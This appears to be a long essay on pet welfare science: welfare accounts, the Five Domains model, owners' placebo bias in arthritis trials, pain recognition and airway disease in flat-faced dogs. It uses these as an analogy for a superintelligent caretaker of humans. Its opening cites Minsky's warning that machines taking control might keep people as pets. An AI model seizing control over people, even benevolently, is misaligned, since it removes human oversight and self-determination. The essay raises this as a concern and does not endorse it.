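# What the science of pet welfare reveals about benevolent care by superior minds

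## What would it mean for a stronger mind to care well for a weaker one?

Animal welfare science is the study of how well animals' lives go for the animals themselves. It grew out of arguments over intensive farming in the 1960s, and researchers have since applied its methods to laboratory animals, zoo animals, wildlife and pets. Pets are unusual because their owners mostly want them to do well. A dog's owner decides what the dog eats, where it sleeps, whether it meets other dogs, when it sees a vet and often when it dies. The dog has little say in these decisions and cannot understand the reasons for them.

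A dog's owner is a caretaker, the more powerful party who decides how another creature lives, and the dog is a dependent. Parents have similar power over small children, but children grow up and can tell their parents how well they were cared for. Pets never can. However, they have many millions of caretakers, nearly all of them well disposed, and vets and biologists can examine the animals to check how often good will leads to a good life.

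People have also used pets to picture the human future. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a report for Life magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, on what might happen if computers took control. Minsky said that people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He meant this as a warning, though some writers have since proposed building a machine caretaker on purpose. Even an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans that has the goals its makers intended, including human welfare, might not care for people well. It could be mistaken about what makes a human life go well, or could know and still arrange things badly. (Sparrow (2023) raises a separate objection in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, that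 a kind owner's pets are still pets.) Minsky recognized that the difficulty of serving human interests did not begin with machines, telling Darrach that people had never managed to guarantee that their own decisions served their own best interests.

### Three accounts of a good life for an animal

To judge a caretaker, we need some idea of what success would be, and experts disagree about that. David Fraser's *Understanding animal welfare* (2008) starts with an example. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the research on gestation stalls, in which pregnant sows cannot walk or socialise, and found serious welfare problems even in the best stalls. The EU went on to ban them from 2013. Soon after the committee's review, Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that stalls could meet the pigs' welfare requirements.

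Both groups were competent and thorough, but they differed over what to count. The Australians relied on survival, weight gain, litter size and disease, reasoning that any serious threat to welfare would show up in those measures. The Europeans also counted fear and frustration, and gave weight to a sow's chance to explore and root in soft ground.

Fraser sorts the views behind such disputes into three accounts of welfare. On the health and functioning account, an animal does well if it is free of disease and injury and its body works as it should. On the feelings account, an animal's welfare depends on what it feels, including pain, fear, hunger, pleasure and comfort. The technical term for these feelings is "affective states", since hunger is not quite an emotion. On the natural living account, an animal does well if it can behave as its kind evolved to, in somewhat natural surroundings.

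The accounts of welfare usually agree, because sick animals tend to feel bad and frustrated ones tend to fall ill. But a caretaker who pursues one of them hard enough can fail on the others. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Harry Harlow wanted a colony of disease-free monkeys, so he took infant macaques from their mothers within hours of birth and raised them in separate cages, where they could see and hear one another but never touch. Their physical health was excellent, but as they grew up they stared into space, circled their cages and rocked for long periods with their heads in their hands. Pursuing naturalness can harm health, since pigs that farrow outdoors can lose more of their newborn and chickens on organic farms often carry heavy loads of parasites. Pursuing pleasure can harm it too. Fraser mentions the Labrador that never goes hungry and is likely to develop heart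 trouble from its weight.

Opinion has since moved towards feelings, and scientists now generally take welfare to be the animal's own subjective state, according to *Two Domains to Five* (2021), a paper on the duties of vets. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* (2025) describes a merger of two of the accounts, in which feelings are products of bodily function and natural living is a useful benchmark for judging what confinement takes away. *From concept to action* (2025) reports that some researchers go further and argue that an animal whose psychological needs are met will probably also be healthy and behave naturally. The Labrador is a difficult case for that claim. A defender can fairly reply that heart disease will eventually feel bad, so a long enough record of the dog's feelings would include it. But this reply depends heavily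 on how far ahead the caretaker looks, and it hardly covers a dog that simply dies early after a contented life.

Fraser doubts that better experiments would settle the matter, because two people can agree on every fact about a barn and still disagree about whether its pigs live well. People argued in much the same terms about workers in the early factories, with critics valuing a simple, natural life and defenders valuing one improved by science and industry. But this doesn't make welfare a matter of taste. Swedish researchers who studied injuries in caged hens found that steep floors damaged the birds' feet and that high, deep feed troughs damaged their necks, and better cages prevented both injuries. And a condition that makes an animal ill, hurts it and stops it doing what it wants to do is bad on all three accounts of welfare, so people can condemn it without choosing among them.

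### One dog on five domains

Vets and welfare scientists, especially in Australia, New Zealand and Europe, often use the Five Domains model to organise their judgements. David Mellor and a colleague published the first version in 1994 for judging how experiments affect laboratory animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version that covers pets and their owners too.

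An assessor examines the animal's nutrition, physical environment, health, and behavioural interactions with its surroundings, other animals and people. The assessor uses evidence from these four domains to infer what the animal is likely to feel, which is the fifth domain, mental state. The model therefore follows the feelings account, treating health and natural behaviour as causes of feelings. A sharp fence counts only as a risk until there are signs that it has hurt the animal, and a toy isn't counted as a benefit until the animal plays with it.

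Mellor and colleagues distinguish feelings that arise inside the body, such as thirst, breathlessness and pain, from feelings about the animal's situation, such as boredom, loneliness and fear. Food, warmth and medicine can relieve the bodily feelings, but on their own they mostly return an animal to a neutral state. Much of what it might enjoy depends on agency, which is its ability to choose, act on its choices and affect what happens to it, so a pet that is well fed, warm and free of disease can still have almost nothing to look forward to.

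In *Changes in the Welfare of an Injured Working Farm Dog*, Littlewood and Mellor (2016) apply the whole procedure to a fictitious dog named Jess. She is a four-year-old bitch who herds sheep in New Zealand, tears a hind leg in barbed wire, has the leg amputated and goes to live with a family as a pet. Each grade combines a letter for harm with a mark from 0 to +++ for enjoyment. The letters are A (no harm), B (low), C1 (mild), C2 (moderate), D1 (marked), D2 (severe) and E (very severe).

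| Domain | Working dog | Trapped in the wire | Three-legged pet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition | C1/0 | C2/0 | A/+ |
| Environment | B/0 | B/0 | A/++ |
| Health | B/++ | D1/0 | A/++ |
| Behaviour | C1/+ | D2/0 | A/+++ |
| Mental state (overall) | C1/+ | D2/0 | A/+++ |

As a working dog, Jess is fit but thin, often hungry and itchy with fleas. She spends about 70% of her time in a small kennel and run, where she paces and barks. As a pet, she gets two good meals a day, sleeps in the lounge, plays with the children and a fox terrier, and occasionally herds a few sheep.

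Judged by feelings, then, Jess's second life, on three legs, is clearly better. The other accounts give less clear results. Someone who cares most about a sound body would count the missing leg against her second life, whatever her mood, and weigh it against the fleas and poor feeding of the first. Littlewood and Mellor give her the better health grade as an amputee because she is in good condition and shows no sign of pain. Judged by natural living, the farm is better while Jess is out on the hills with the other dogs, doing what her ancestors were bred for, but much worse when she is shut in the kennel.

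The grades are all matters of judgement. If Jess had spent 80% of the day in the kennel, Littlewood and Mellor would have lowered her overall grade to C2/0, or to D2/0 if she had never been let out. They reject numerical scores because they think people would average them without thinking and treat the result as precise.

Others have used numbers anyway, and Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*. They accept the model as a checklist of what might be going wrong for an animal. But they argue that scoring depends on panels of experts or interested parties, that few studies explain how the panels were chosen, and that hardly anyone has tested whether repeating an assessment would give the same result. A zookeeper on such a panel may well favour the way the zoo already does things. *Updating the Five Provisions* (2026) replies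 that much of this criticism concerns ranking options, such as ways of controlling wildlife, and doesn't apply to planning care. It grants that inferring feelings and adding them up is hard for any method with several dimensions. Mellor and colleagues had already conceded that nobody knows how to weigh one feeling against another, which rules out a single score for quality of life. This suggests trusting the model to detect hunger in a dog that looks fit, and trusting large differences such as the one between Jess's two lives, but a difference of one plus sign would mean very little.

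### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so every assessment infers them from signs. Owner-assessed welfare is the owner's judgement of how well an animal is doing. Measured welfare is how well the animal is doing according to clinical tests, behaviour, physiology or choice experiments. Even these measures are only evidence of what the animal feels, and each method misses different things.

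A vet examines an animal for disease, injury, lameness and poor body condition, including problems the owner hasn't noticed. Harlow's monkeys would have passed this examination despite their psychological distress. An examination also shows an animal's condition at only one moment, in a place that frightens many animals. After her operation, Jess shows signs of pain at 11 p.m. and again at 7 a.m., each time just before a dose of morphine. Nobody watches her in between, so nobody knows how long she has been in pain.

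Observers who record behaviour over hours or days can detect fear, boredom and play that no blood test shows, but behaviour is hard to interpret. Pacing is a recognised sign of a poor environment, yet it may also relieve some of the distress, so a dog that paces is not necessarily worse off than a quiet one nearby. Jess, too, is lying still when the farmer first sees her in the wire. Fish are even harder to read. *Fish Welfare in the Ornamental Trade* (2025), a review of the aquarium business, notes that they lack the facial expressions and cries by which people recognise distress in mammals.

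Physiological measures include heart rate and the hormone cortisol, which rises under stress. A New Zealand group used cortisol to study the removal of calves' horns. Cortisol rose sharply right after the procedure, and a local anaesthetic blocked that rise. Cortisol rose again several hours later, probably as the anaesthetic wore off, and preventing this second rise required adding a longer-acting painkiller. If the researchers had stopped sampling after the first hour, they would have concluded that the anaesthetic was enough. Cortisol also rises with exercise and excitement, so a high reading does not by itself show distress, and many aquarium fish are too small to give enough blood for the usual test.

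Preference tests come closest to asking the animal what it wants. The experimenter lets it choose between options, or makes it work for one of them and measures how much effort it will spend. Zebrafish, for example, will stay in otherwise unfavourable water if it contains a painkiller. But an animal can choose only among the options it is given, based on what it can sense and remember. The Labrador would choose the food. Fraser gives the example of smokers who are miserable while they quit but accept the misery for the sake of their health, whereas a dog on a diet cannot agree to that trade-off.

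Owner questionnaires draw on knowledge that no scientist has, because owners see their animals at home every day for years. But this closeness can also bias their answers. Serpell (2019), in *How happy is your pet?*, argues that bias is likely to be especially strong with dogs, cats and other pets, because owners grow attached to them and think of them in human terms. A structured form may help. *Introducing the Mellorater* (2024) presents an app that takes owners through the Five Domains, though owners still make the judgements.

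When these methods conflict, which one to trust depends on the question. A vet's finding of heart disease should outweigh an owner's report that the dog seems fine, but the vet may have nothing to add about whether the dog is lonely in the afternoons.

### Four senses of "benevolent", and four people who share the job

To call a caretaker benevolent can mean that they feel affection for the dependent, intend its good, know what its good consists in, or actually do it good. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish these meanings, but Jess's farmer shows how easily a caretaker can fit some and not others. He strokes and praises her when she works well, and he drives her to the vet on the evening of the accident. He also underfeeds her, treats her fleas once a year and asks the vet to keep costs down, so she goes to her new home the day after the amputation and is probably in significant pain within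 hours of arriving. His affection seems real, but he has to weigh her good against his budget, and he may not know how much hunger and confinement harm her.

Good outcomes also don't require affection. The engineers of better hen cages did not need to be fond of hens. A vet who puts a catheter into a frightened dog is helping it, though the dog cannot know that. Mellor and colleagues list unintended harm from people to whom an animal is bonded among the ways humans damage welfare. The outcome is what counts for the dependent, and the other three senses matter mainly as reasons to expect a good or bad one. Affection is a partial exception, since a familiar person's company can itself make an animal feel safe. The distinctions also affect which remedies work, because information may help a caretaker who means well but lacks knowledge, but will do little to change one who knows and has other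 priorities.

A pet seldom has only one caretaker. A breeder chooses its parents, which determines much of its body. A seller controls how it lives before the sale and what the customer hears about its needs. A buyer decides which animal to pay for, and therefore which kind breeders will produce next. The owner controls everything after the sale. The buyer and owner are usually the same person at different times, but the buyer chooses before bonding with the animal and often before knowing much about it.

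The chain is longer still in the aquarium trade. A fish may pass from a catcher or breeder through a holding facility, an exporter, an importer, a wholesaler and a shop before it reaches a home, and a single death costs each of these businesses very little. *Fish Welfare in the Ornamental Trade* reports from first-hand experience that sellers sometimes warn customers that a fish will not live well in their tank, and that the customers usually buy it anyway because it is cheap.

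## Can owners tell how their animals are doing?

An owner can do something about a dog's pain only after noticing it. Owners see their animals every day, but Serpell warned that attachment is likely to bias what they report. Researchers can check for this bias in trials of arthritis drugs, because some of the dogs get a placebo. Those dogs should not change much beyond the usual fluctuations of the disease. If their owners report an improvement, researchers can compare the report with measurements of how the dogs walk.

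Osteoarthritis is the most common form of arthritis in dogs. The cartilage in a joint wears away, the joint hurts and the dog starts to limp. By one estimate, up to a fifth of adult dogs have it. The disease changes slowly and sometimes flares up, so even an attentive owner may struggle to tell whether a dog is better than it was last month.

### How a force plate measures lameness

A force plate is a flat sensor set into a walkway. When a dog steps on it, the plate records how hard the paw presses down, and a computer plots the force over the course of the step. The top of the curve is the peak vertical force. The area under it, the vertical impulse, also reflects how long the dog keeps its weight on the leg. Researchers call these measurements ground reaction forces because the ground pushes back on the paw as hard as the paw pushes down. A dog with a sore leg puts less weight on it, so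 both measurements drop, and they rise again if a drug relieves the pain.

A dog that moves faster hits the ground harder, so the measurement has to control for speed. In *Clinical efficacy of Curcuvet and Boswellic acid combined with conventional nutraceutical product*, a trial of food supplements, each dog first wandered over a four-metre walkway for at least 15 minutes to get used to the place. The researchers then walked it across the plate until they had five valid passes, discarding any pass slower than 1 metre per second or faster than 1.3.

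In *Measuring Arthritis Pain in Dogs*, a vet who blogs as SkeptVet describes the force plate as the gold standard for testing arthritis drugs. Nobody's hopes can change the reading, but the plate measures only how a dog loads its legs during a few steps in a strange room. A dog that walks no better might still be sleeping better at home.

### Fifty-eight dogs on a dummy drug

Conzemius and Evans (2012), in *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis*, studied the 58 dogs given a placebo in a large trial of an anti-inflammatory drug. Every two weeks for six weeks, the owners and the dogs' own vets judged whether each dog was better, worse or the same, and the dogs walked over force plates. Neither owners nor vets knew which dogs were getting the drug, but they knew that each dog had an even chance of getting the placebo, as Whole Dog Journal's *Your Dog & The "Placebo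 Effect"* notes.

Conzemius and Evans counted a dog as improved or worse on the force plate if its ground reaction forces had changed by at least 5% over the 42 days. The owners' percentages come from Whole Dog Journal, and the numbers of dogs beside them are calculated from the total of 58.

| | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners' reports | 50% (29 dogs) | 40% (23 dogs) | 10% (6 dogs) |
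| Force plate | 12% (7 dogs) | 79% (46 dogs) | 9% (5 dogs) |

So at least 22 owners saw an improvement that the plate did not detect. This is the caregiver placebo effect, in which a caretaker reports that an animal has improved on a dummy treatment when objective measures show no change. Conzemius and Evans's definition also covers owners who report no change in a dog that has got worse. The seven dogs that did improve may not have improved for long. According to SkeptVet's *Caregiver Placebo Effects*, changes of up to 5% were not unusual in these dogs, and random variation would produce about the same result, with seven dogs improving and five getting worse.

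The vets did little better. They showed the effect in 40 to 45% of dogs when they watched the dogs walk or trot or felt the joint for pain. They showed it less often when they judged posture (25.9%) or the dog's willingness to have the opposite leg lifted (31.0%), which makes it stand on the sore one. The effect also grew as the trial went on, although the dogs' average forces did not change.

Conzemius and Evans give the owners' figure as 39.7% in their abstract and 56.9% in the body of the paper, which correspond to 23 and 33 of the 58 dogs. When a reader pointed this out, SkeptVet guessed that it was a typing error, but it makes a large difference to what we can conclude about owners. If the owners' answers in the table come from the same visit, the lower figure is possible only if owners reported at least six of the seven real improvements, along with more than twenty unconfirmed ones,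 and the higher figure only if they reported at most one of the seven. Later researchers seem to have used the higher figure. *Evaluation of intra-articular injection of collagen-elastin hydrogel microparticles* (2026), a trial of injections for arthritic elbows, puts the effect at roughly 45 to 57%.

That elbow trial had no placebo group, so the owners and vets knew every dog was getting an active treatment. Several of their ratings improved during the trial, but gait analysis and activity monitors showed no significant change in either group. The researchers did not count the better ratings as evidence that the injections worked.

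### Why people see improvement

The obvious explanation is hope, since an owner who gives a dog a pill expects it to help and pays more attention to the good days. Whole Dog Journal describes an early trial of gold beads implanted near dogs' hips. Among owners whose dogs received the placebo, those who felt certain that their dogs had the real treatment reported the greatest improvement. Hope could explain this, but the perceived improvement could equally have caused the certainty, since an owner who thinks the dog is walking better will conclude that it must have had the beads. Owners who have put money and effort into a treatment also have a reason not to find it useless.

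Owners may also want to please the vet, or at least not disappoint one who has been kind to the dog. People change what they report when they know researchers are watching them, but I don't expect this to explain much here.

 The vets had less reason to please anyone, and they made the same mistake about as often.

Another possibility is regression to the mean. Arthritis has good and bad spells, and owners are most likely to sign a dog up for a trial during a bad one, so many dogs would look better a few weeks later on any treatment or none. This cannot explain much in the 58 dogs, because dogs recovering from a bad spell should also put more weight on the arthritic leg, and on average these dogs didn't.

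Natural ups and downs in symptoms may explain more of the improvement on placebo in epilepsy. *Placebo effect in canine epilepsy trials* (Muñana, Zhang and Patterson, 2010) pooled three trials with 34 dogs in total. According to Whole Dog Journal, 79% of owners whose dogs were on placebo recorded fewer seizures, and 29% recorded a drop of more than half. A seizure is much harder to misjudge than a slight limp, so many of these dogs probably did have fewer seizures. A natural lull after a bad spell would produce that result.

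Some of the improvement owners see may also be real and come from the trial itself. Margaret Gruen, a vet at North Carolina State University, says in *Countering the caregiver placebo effect* (2014) that giving medicine every day changes how an owner relates to an animal and how the animal behaves. Owners in a trial may also walk their dogs more regularly or watch their dogs' weight. If a dog feels better because it gets more company, its owner is right to report an improvement and mistaken only in crediting it to the pill.

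### Do dogs on placebo really walk better?

The comparison with the force plate is fair only if a placebo doesn't change the plate's readings, and one trial seemed to cast doubt on this. In *Effect of analgesic therapy on clinical outcome measures in a randomized controlled trial* (2012), Malek, Sample and colleagues gave 49 dogs with arthritic hips one of three drugs or a placebo for two weeks. They reported placebo effects on every measure they used, including gait, and suggested caregiver bias or regression to the mean as the cause.

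Other veterinary researchers objected that the gait data could not support this. The placebo dogs' peak force rose by an average of 2.8% of body weight, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the dogs differed, was 10.6%. More than half the dogs in the trial had other problems with their bones, joints or muscles, and the permitted speeds included both walking and trotting. The plate measurements also showed no benefit from carprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug that had improved dogs' gait in earlier trials. The critics pointed to 40 placebo dogs from other trials, whose average peak force had fallen slightly over 28 days.

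In reply, a member of Malek's team defended the mixed group of dogs as closer to what vets see in practice, but agreed that the improvement in gait on placebo was not statistically significant. The critics' argument is stronger, because a trial with only 12 dogs on placebo gives little reason to think that a dummy pill makes a dog walk better. The trial does show how easily badly controlled force plate measurements can miss the effect of a drug that works. Owners' questionnaire scores improved significantly on carprofen but not on placebo, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

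### What owners can detect

Owners do much better when researchers ask them specific questions. The Canine Brief Pain Inventory has four questions about how bad a dog's pain is, for instance at its worst and on average. Six more are about how much the pain interferes with the dog's life, including getting up from the floor and climbing stairs. *Comparison of Force Plate Gait Analysis and Owner Assessment of Pain* (Brown, Boston and Farrar, 2013) tested the inventory against the force plate in 68 arthritic dogs. Each dog got carprofen or a placebo for two weeks, and the owners did not know which.

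Owners of dogs on carprofen reported a greater fall in pain than owners of dogs on placebo, and the dogs on carprofen put more weight on their sore legs when measured on a force plate. But a dog whose owner reported a large improvement was no more likely than any other to show one on the force plate.

Brown and colleagues suggest that owners were judging something other than lameness, such as how lively the dog was at home. SkeptVet finds this plausible but incomplete. If the drug reduces pain, and less pain makes dogs both limp less and act livelier, then the dogs that limp less should mostly be the livelier ones. Similarly, he argues, patients who say a nausea drug makes them feel less sick should also vomit less. He concludes that owners are detecting some change in behaviour, but that the change may not reflect pain.

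A simpler explanation may be that both the owner's score and the plate's figure vary from day to day, which affects a two-week change calculated from just two readings. Averaging over dozens of dogs removes most of that variation and leaves the effect of the drug, but in a single dog the variation can easily hide the effect. If so, the questionnaire is sound, but an owner can learn rather little from it about one dog.

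Cats are harder to test than dogs, and their owners' reports are at least as favorable when the animals are given a placebo. *Caregiver placebo effect in analgesic clinical trials for cats* (Gruen, Dorman and Lascelles, 2017) compared owners' scores with activity monitor readings for 96 cats in five trials. Depending on the trial, 54 to 74% of the placebo cats counted as successes by their owners' scores, and 10 to 63% by the monitor readings. The owners' scores were still better than guesses, since 36% of the cats that counted as successes by those scores had also become more active by the monitor's standard, compared with 19% of the cats that counted as failures.

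In an earlier trial, some of the same researchers found a way around the owners' optimism. *Detection of Clinically Relevant Pain Relief in Cats with Degenerative Joint Disease* (Gruen, Griffith and colleagues, 2014) studied 58 cats with painful joints. For the first two weeks, all the owners knowingly gave a placebo so the cats could get used to being dosed. For the next three weeks, some cats got the painkiller meloxicam and the rest got a placebo, without the owners knowing which. Then all the cats got a placebo for three more weeks, without the owners knowing that anything had changed.

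At the end of the treatment period, owners in both groups reported large improvements, with no detectable difference between the groups. If the trial had ended there, as a conventional one would have, the drug would have seemed to do nothing. But in the last three weeks, owners reported clear worsening in more of the cats that had been on meloxicam than in the other group. Hope can make owners see an improvement that isn't there, but it is unlikely to make them see a relapse, and these owners had no reason to expect one. So they could notice pain coming back, even though their earlier reports had not shown that the drug relieved it. The result was only just significant on one of the two questionnaires (P = 0.048), and no later trial seems to have replicated it.

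Owners can sometimes detect relief directly as well. In *Efficacy and Safety of an Anti-nerve Growth Factor Antibody (Frunevetmab)* (2021), researchers injected 126 cats with either an antibody meant to relieve pain or a placebo. By six weeks, owners reported significantly more improvement on questionnaires if their cats had received the antibody. Activity monitors also showed a smaller drop in activity in those cats, 0.9% compared with 9.3% in the placebo group. In *An un-commissioned randomized, placebo-controlled double-blind study* of fish oil for arthritic dogs, 60.6% of owners whose dogs got the oil guessed that their dogs had received it, compared with 31.4% of owners whose dogs got the placebo.

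### Pain that nobody is treating yet

In all these trials, someone had already noticed that the animal was in pain. At home, an owner has to notice it unprompted, and whether they do seems to depend heavily on how the pain shows.

Gardeweg, Picard and van Herwijnen (2026), in *The abilities in dog pain sign recognition*, gave written descriptions of three dogs to 530 dog owners and 117 people without a dog. One dog had a slipping kneecap, and it hopped and held up a hind leg. Of the owners, 97% thought this dog was likely to be in pain, as did 92% of the others. Another dog, which had a painful inflammation of the bones, followed the adults of the family around, was restless at night, no longer slept curled up and cut its walks short. Only 53% of the owners and 55% of the others thought this dog was likely to be in pain.

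Owners were also less likely than people without a dog to see turning the head or body away as a possible sign of pain (52% against 67%). Gardeweg and colleagues suggest that owners have learned to read it as a sign of stress or fear, and so may not think of pain. The groups were not well matched, since the owners were older and nearly half of the people without a dog had lived with one before. Still, owners should have shown some advantage if years with a dog taught people to recognise quiet pain. Experience of a dog in pain did seem to help, as 62% of owners who had been through that thought pain likely in the restless dog, against 46% of other owners.

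In *Acute pain sign recognition by dog owners in a home setting* (Gardeweg, Valtolina and colleagues, 2026), the owners of 51 dogs just home from a veterinary hospital scored their own dogs' pain from 0 to 10 and filmed any behaviour they thought showed it. Three vets then scored the films. The owners' average score was 3.4, and the vets' averages were 3.9, 4.2 and 4.6. Only one vet's scores correlated significantly with the owners', and that correlation was weak (0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

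The study is poor evidence that owners underestimate pain. The owners' average covers all 51 dogs, but the films covered only 22, presumably including many of those that worried their owners most. During the first three days at home, the gap between owners' and vets' scores nearly disappeared, with the owners at 4.3 and the vets at 4.3, 4.3 and 5.2. The vets' scores were also an imperfect standard, because the clips they judged lasted less than a minute on average, and two of the vets gave higher scores to dogs on gabapentin, a painkiller that can make a dog drowsy and unsteady. Those dogs had mostly had more painful operations, though, so the higher scores may have been correct. The study does show that owners and vets often disagree about which dogs are in pain.

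According to the American Animal Hospital Association's guideline *Chronic Pain Assessment in Dogs*, owners can detect long-lasting pain by comparing a dog's behaviour with what is normal for it, but they may find some other reason for the change and put off acting for several months. For example, an owner may think an old dog has stopped jumping into the car because of its age.

### Reading a dog's mood

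Many owners believe that their dogs look guilty after doing something forbidden. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. While the owner was away, either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. The owner then returned and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. Dogs showed more of the guilty look when they were scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The look therefore depended more on how the owner was behaving than on what the dog had done.

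Julie Hecht, a dog researcher, later tested whether owners could do better with their own dogs. When they had only the dog's greeting to go on, they could not tell whether it had eaten the food while they were out. At home there are usually other clues, such as a chewed shoe, and an owner who has seen the shoe can easily see guilt in the dog. If the guilty look is a response to an angry person, an owner who takes it for a confession may keep scolding a dog that is already frightened.

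Stress is a more common problem than supposed guilt, and owners recognise it unevenly. Mariti, Gazzano and colleagues (2012), in *Perception of dogs' stress by their owners*, concluded from a questionnaire that some owners can protect their dogs from stressful situations, but many need help interpreting what they see. Men more often rated their dogs' stress as low, and women as moderate. Mariti, Guerrini and colleagues (2017), in *The perception of cat stress by Italian owners*, found that more than two-thirds of owners regarded a behaviour as a possible sign of stress only if it was very prominent, common or potentially disturbing, such as excessive crying, flattened ears or urinating outside the litter tray. Some of these behaviours are also a nuisance to the owner, so stress is easier to overlook in a cat that causes no trouble.

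In the pilot study *The assessment of dog welfare in the waiting room of a veterinary clinic*, researchers compared owners' ratings of their dogs' stress with those of an animal behaviour specialist. Dogs that the specialist rated as highly stressed were more likely to stop and refuse to move on the way into the consulting room, which suggests that the specialist's ratings reflected a real difference between the dogs. The researchers concluded that the owners could not assess their dogs' stress accurately in that setting.

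Experience with dogs seems to help people recognise fear, even if it does not help them recognise quiet pain. Whole Dog Journal describes a test in which more than 70% of dog professionals identified fearful dogs they did not know, compared with 60% of owners and 35% of people without a dog. About one in six of the people without a dog mistook a fearful dog for a happy one.

### Which errors lean one way

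If owners' mistakes were random, some would overrate their animals' welfare and others would underrate it, and the average over many owners would be about right. The disagreement between owners and vets over dogs just home from hospital looks mostly random, and the mismatch between questionnaire and force plate results for individual dogs probably does too. Random mistakes do little harm in a large trial, but they still matter for the dog whose owner is wrong.

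After treatment, the mistakes lean towards good news. Owners of the 58 dogs reported about four times as many improvements as the plate recorded, but almost the same number of dogs getting worse. A larger trial would not remove that error, because most of the added owners would be hopeful too. It takes a placebo group or a measurement that hope cannot affect. (Researchers are also working on software that scores pain from animals' faces.)

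Owners also seem to miss quiet, lasting pain more often than they imagine pain that isn't there. In the written cases, 29% of owners thought pain unlikely in the dog with inflamed bones, while only 9% thought it likely in a healthy dog excited by the neighbours' rabbits. The comparison is rough, since one case may have been harder to judge than the other. But owners make similar mistakes about overweight dogs and about flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, where a constant problem comes to look normal.

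The guilty look fits neither pattern, because the direction of the mistake depends on what the owner already believes. Owners may see guilt if they suspect the dog of misbehaving, or an ordinary greeting if they don't.

Mistakes that make an arthritic dog seem better off than it is can add up. Its owner may take the early stiffness for old age and wait months before seeing a vet. If the vet then prescribes a treatment that doesn't work, the owner may well report that the dog is better, and the vet may agree after watching it walk.

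## Why do people who love dogs breed dogs that struggle to breathe?

The owner of an arthritic dog can compare how it walks now with how it walked before, but the owner of a pug may never have heard it breathe quietly. Pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs are brachycephalic, meaning that people have bred them to have short skulls and flat faces, and many of them have trouble breathing from a young age. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the harm that comes from breeding dogs for extreme shapes. It reports that 17.6% of the dogs in a British study of over two million in 2019 belonged to a brachycephalic breed, and that the French bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old.

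An owner who misses arthritis has failed to notice a disease that came with age. With flat-faced dogs, breeders and buyers chose the shape of head that causes the disease. Dan O'Neill, who has studied these breeds for years, calls the issue "as much a human problem as it is a dog problem" in the Royal Veterinary College's *Love is blind?*

### From a short skull to a narrow airway

Breeding for a flat face shortens the bones of the muzzle, but the soft tissue inside does not shrink to match. The nostrils are often little more than slits. Behind them, the scrolls of bone that line the nose can grow into the air passage. The soft palate, the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth, is too long and thick and blocks part of the throat. Some dogs, especially bulldogs, also have an unusually narrow windpipe.

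Narrowing a dog's airway slightly makes it much harder to breathe through. When air flows smoothly through a round tube, resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the tube's width, so a tube 20% narrower has about 2.4 times the resistance. A dog's throat is neither smooth nor round, but the same principle applies.

The dog makes up for its narrow airway by breathing in harder, which lowers the pressure inside the airway and sucks its soft walls inward. *Prevalence and severity of laryngeal collapse in dogs undergoing surgery* describes how the larynx, or voice box, can then collapse. First, small pouches beside the vocal cords turn inside out and bulge into the airway. Later the cartilage loses its stiffness and folds inward, and in the worst cases the top of the larynx caves in. The effort of breathing can therefore make the airway even narrower. McGreevy and colleagues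 mention a dog whose larynx had collapsed at four and a half months. The whole disorder is called brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS.

Liu, Sargan and colleagues (2015), in *Characterisation of Brachycephalic Obstructive Airway Syndrome in French Bulldogs*, measured the syndrome's effect on airflow. They put each dog, awake and unsedated, in a clear box and recorded the slight pressure changes from its breathing. Breathing in pulls the airway walls together and breathing out pushes them apart, so a blocked airway should slow the air more on the way in. In French bulldogs with the syndrome, the fastest flow out averaged 1.32 times the fastest flow in. The ratio was 0.99 in French bulldogs without significant signs and 0.84 in dogs of other, mostly longer-nosed breeds.

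BOAS affects a dog's sleep, cooling and exercise as well as the sound it makes. Throat muscles relax during sleep, so some dogs sleep sitting up, or with a toy in their mouth, to keep the airway open. Dogs cool themselves mainly by panting, but a dog with BOAS cannot move enough air, and the effort produces more heat. McGreevy and colleagues describe a heat experiment in which 5 of 52 flat-faced dogs had to be withdrawn because of breathing distress, compared with none of the 53 other dogs. They also report that 88% of dogs referred for airway surgery could tolerate very little exercise, and that this problem began at just over a year old on average. Those were severe cases, since surgeons seldom see mild ones. Milder cases can get worse too, because a dog that cannot run gains weight easily, and fat around the throat narrows the airway further.

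### How many dogs have it

Vets usually grade BOAS by listening to a dog's throat before and after a three-minute run. A grade 0 dog makes no abnormal noise. A grade 1 dog makes noise the vet can hear only through a stethoscope. A grade 2 dog makes noise the vet can hear without one, and a grade 3 dog cannot exercise properly or shows real distress. Vets count grades 2 and 3 as clinically significant disease.

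Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026) report the largest recent set of results in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*. They analysed over 4,000 British tests and found clinical brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) in 15.6% of French bulldogs, 18.9% of English bulldogs and 19.8% of pugs. Rates are very different in other samples, such as the 810 dogs of several breeds in *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* and the dogs scanned at a clinic in *Vertebral Vascular Canal Dysplasia in Three Brachycephalic Breeds*.

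| Dogs examined | Grade 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- |
| British dogs in a voluntary breeding scheme (Ilska and colleagues) | 16–20% |
| Finnish dogs in a breeding test | 23% |
| 70 French bulldogs volunteered by owners and breeders (Liu and colleagues) | 43% |
| Earlier cohorts of about 200 dogs per breed (cited by Ilska and colleagues) | 51–64% |
| 345 dogs scanned at a clinic | 91% |

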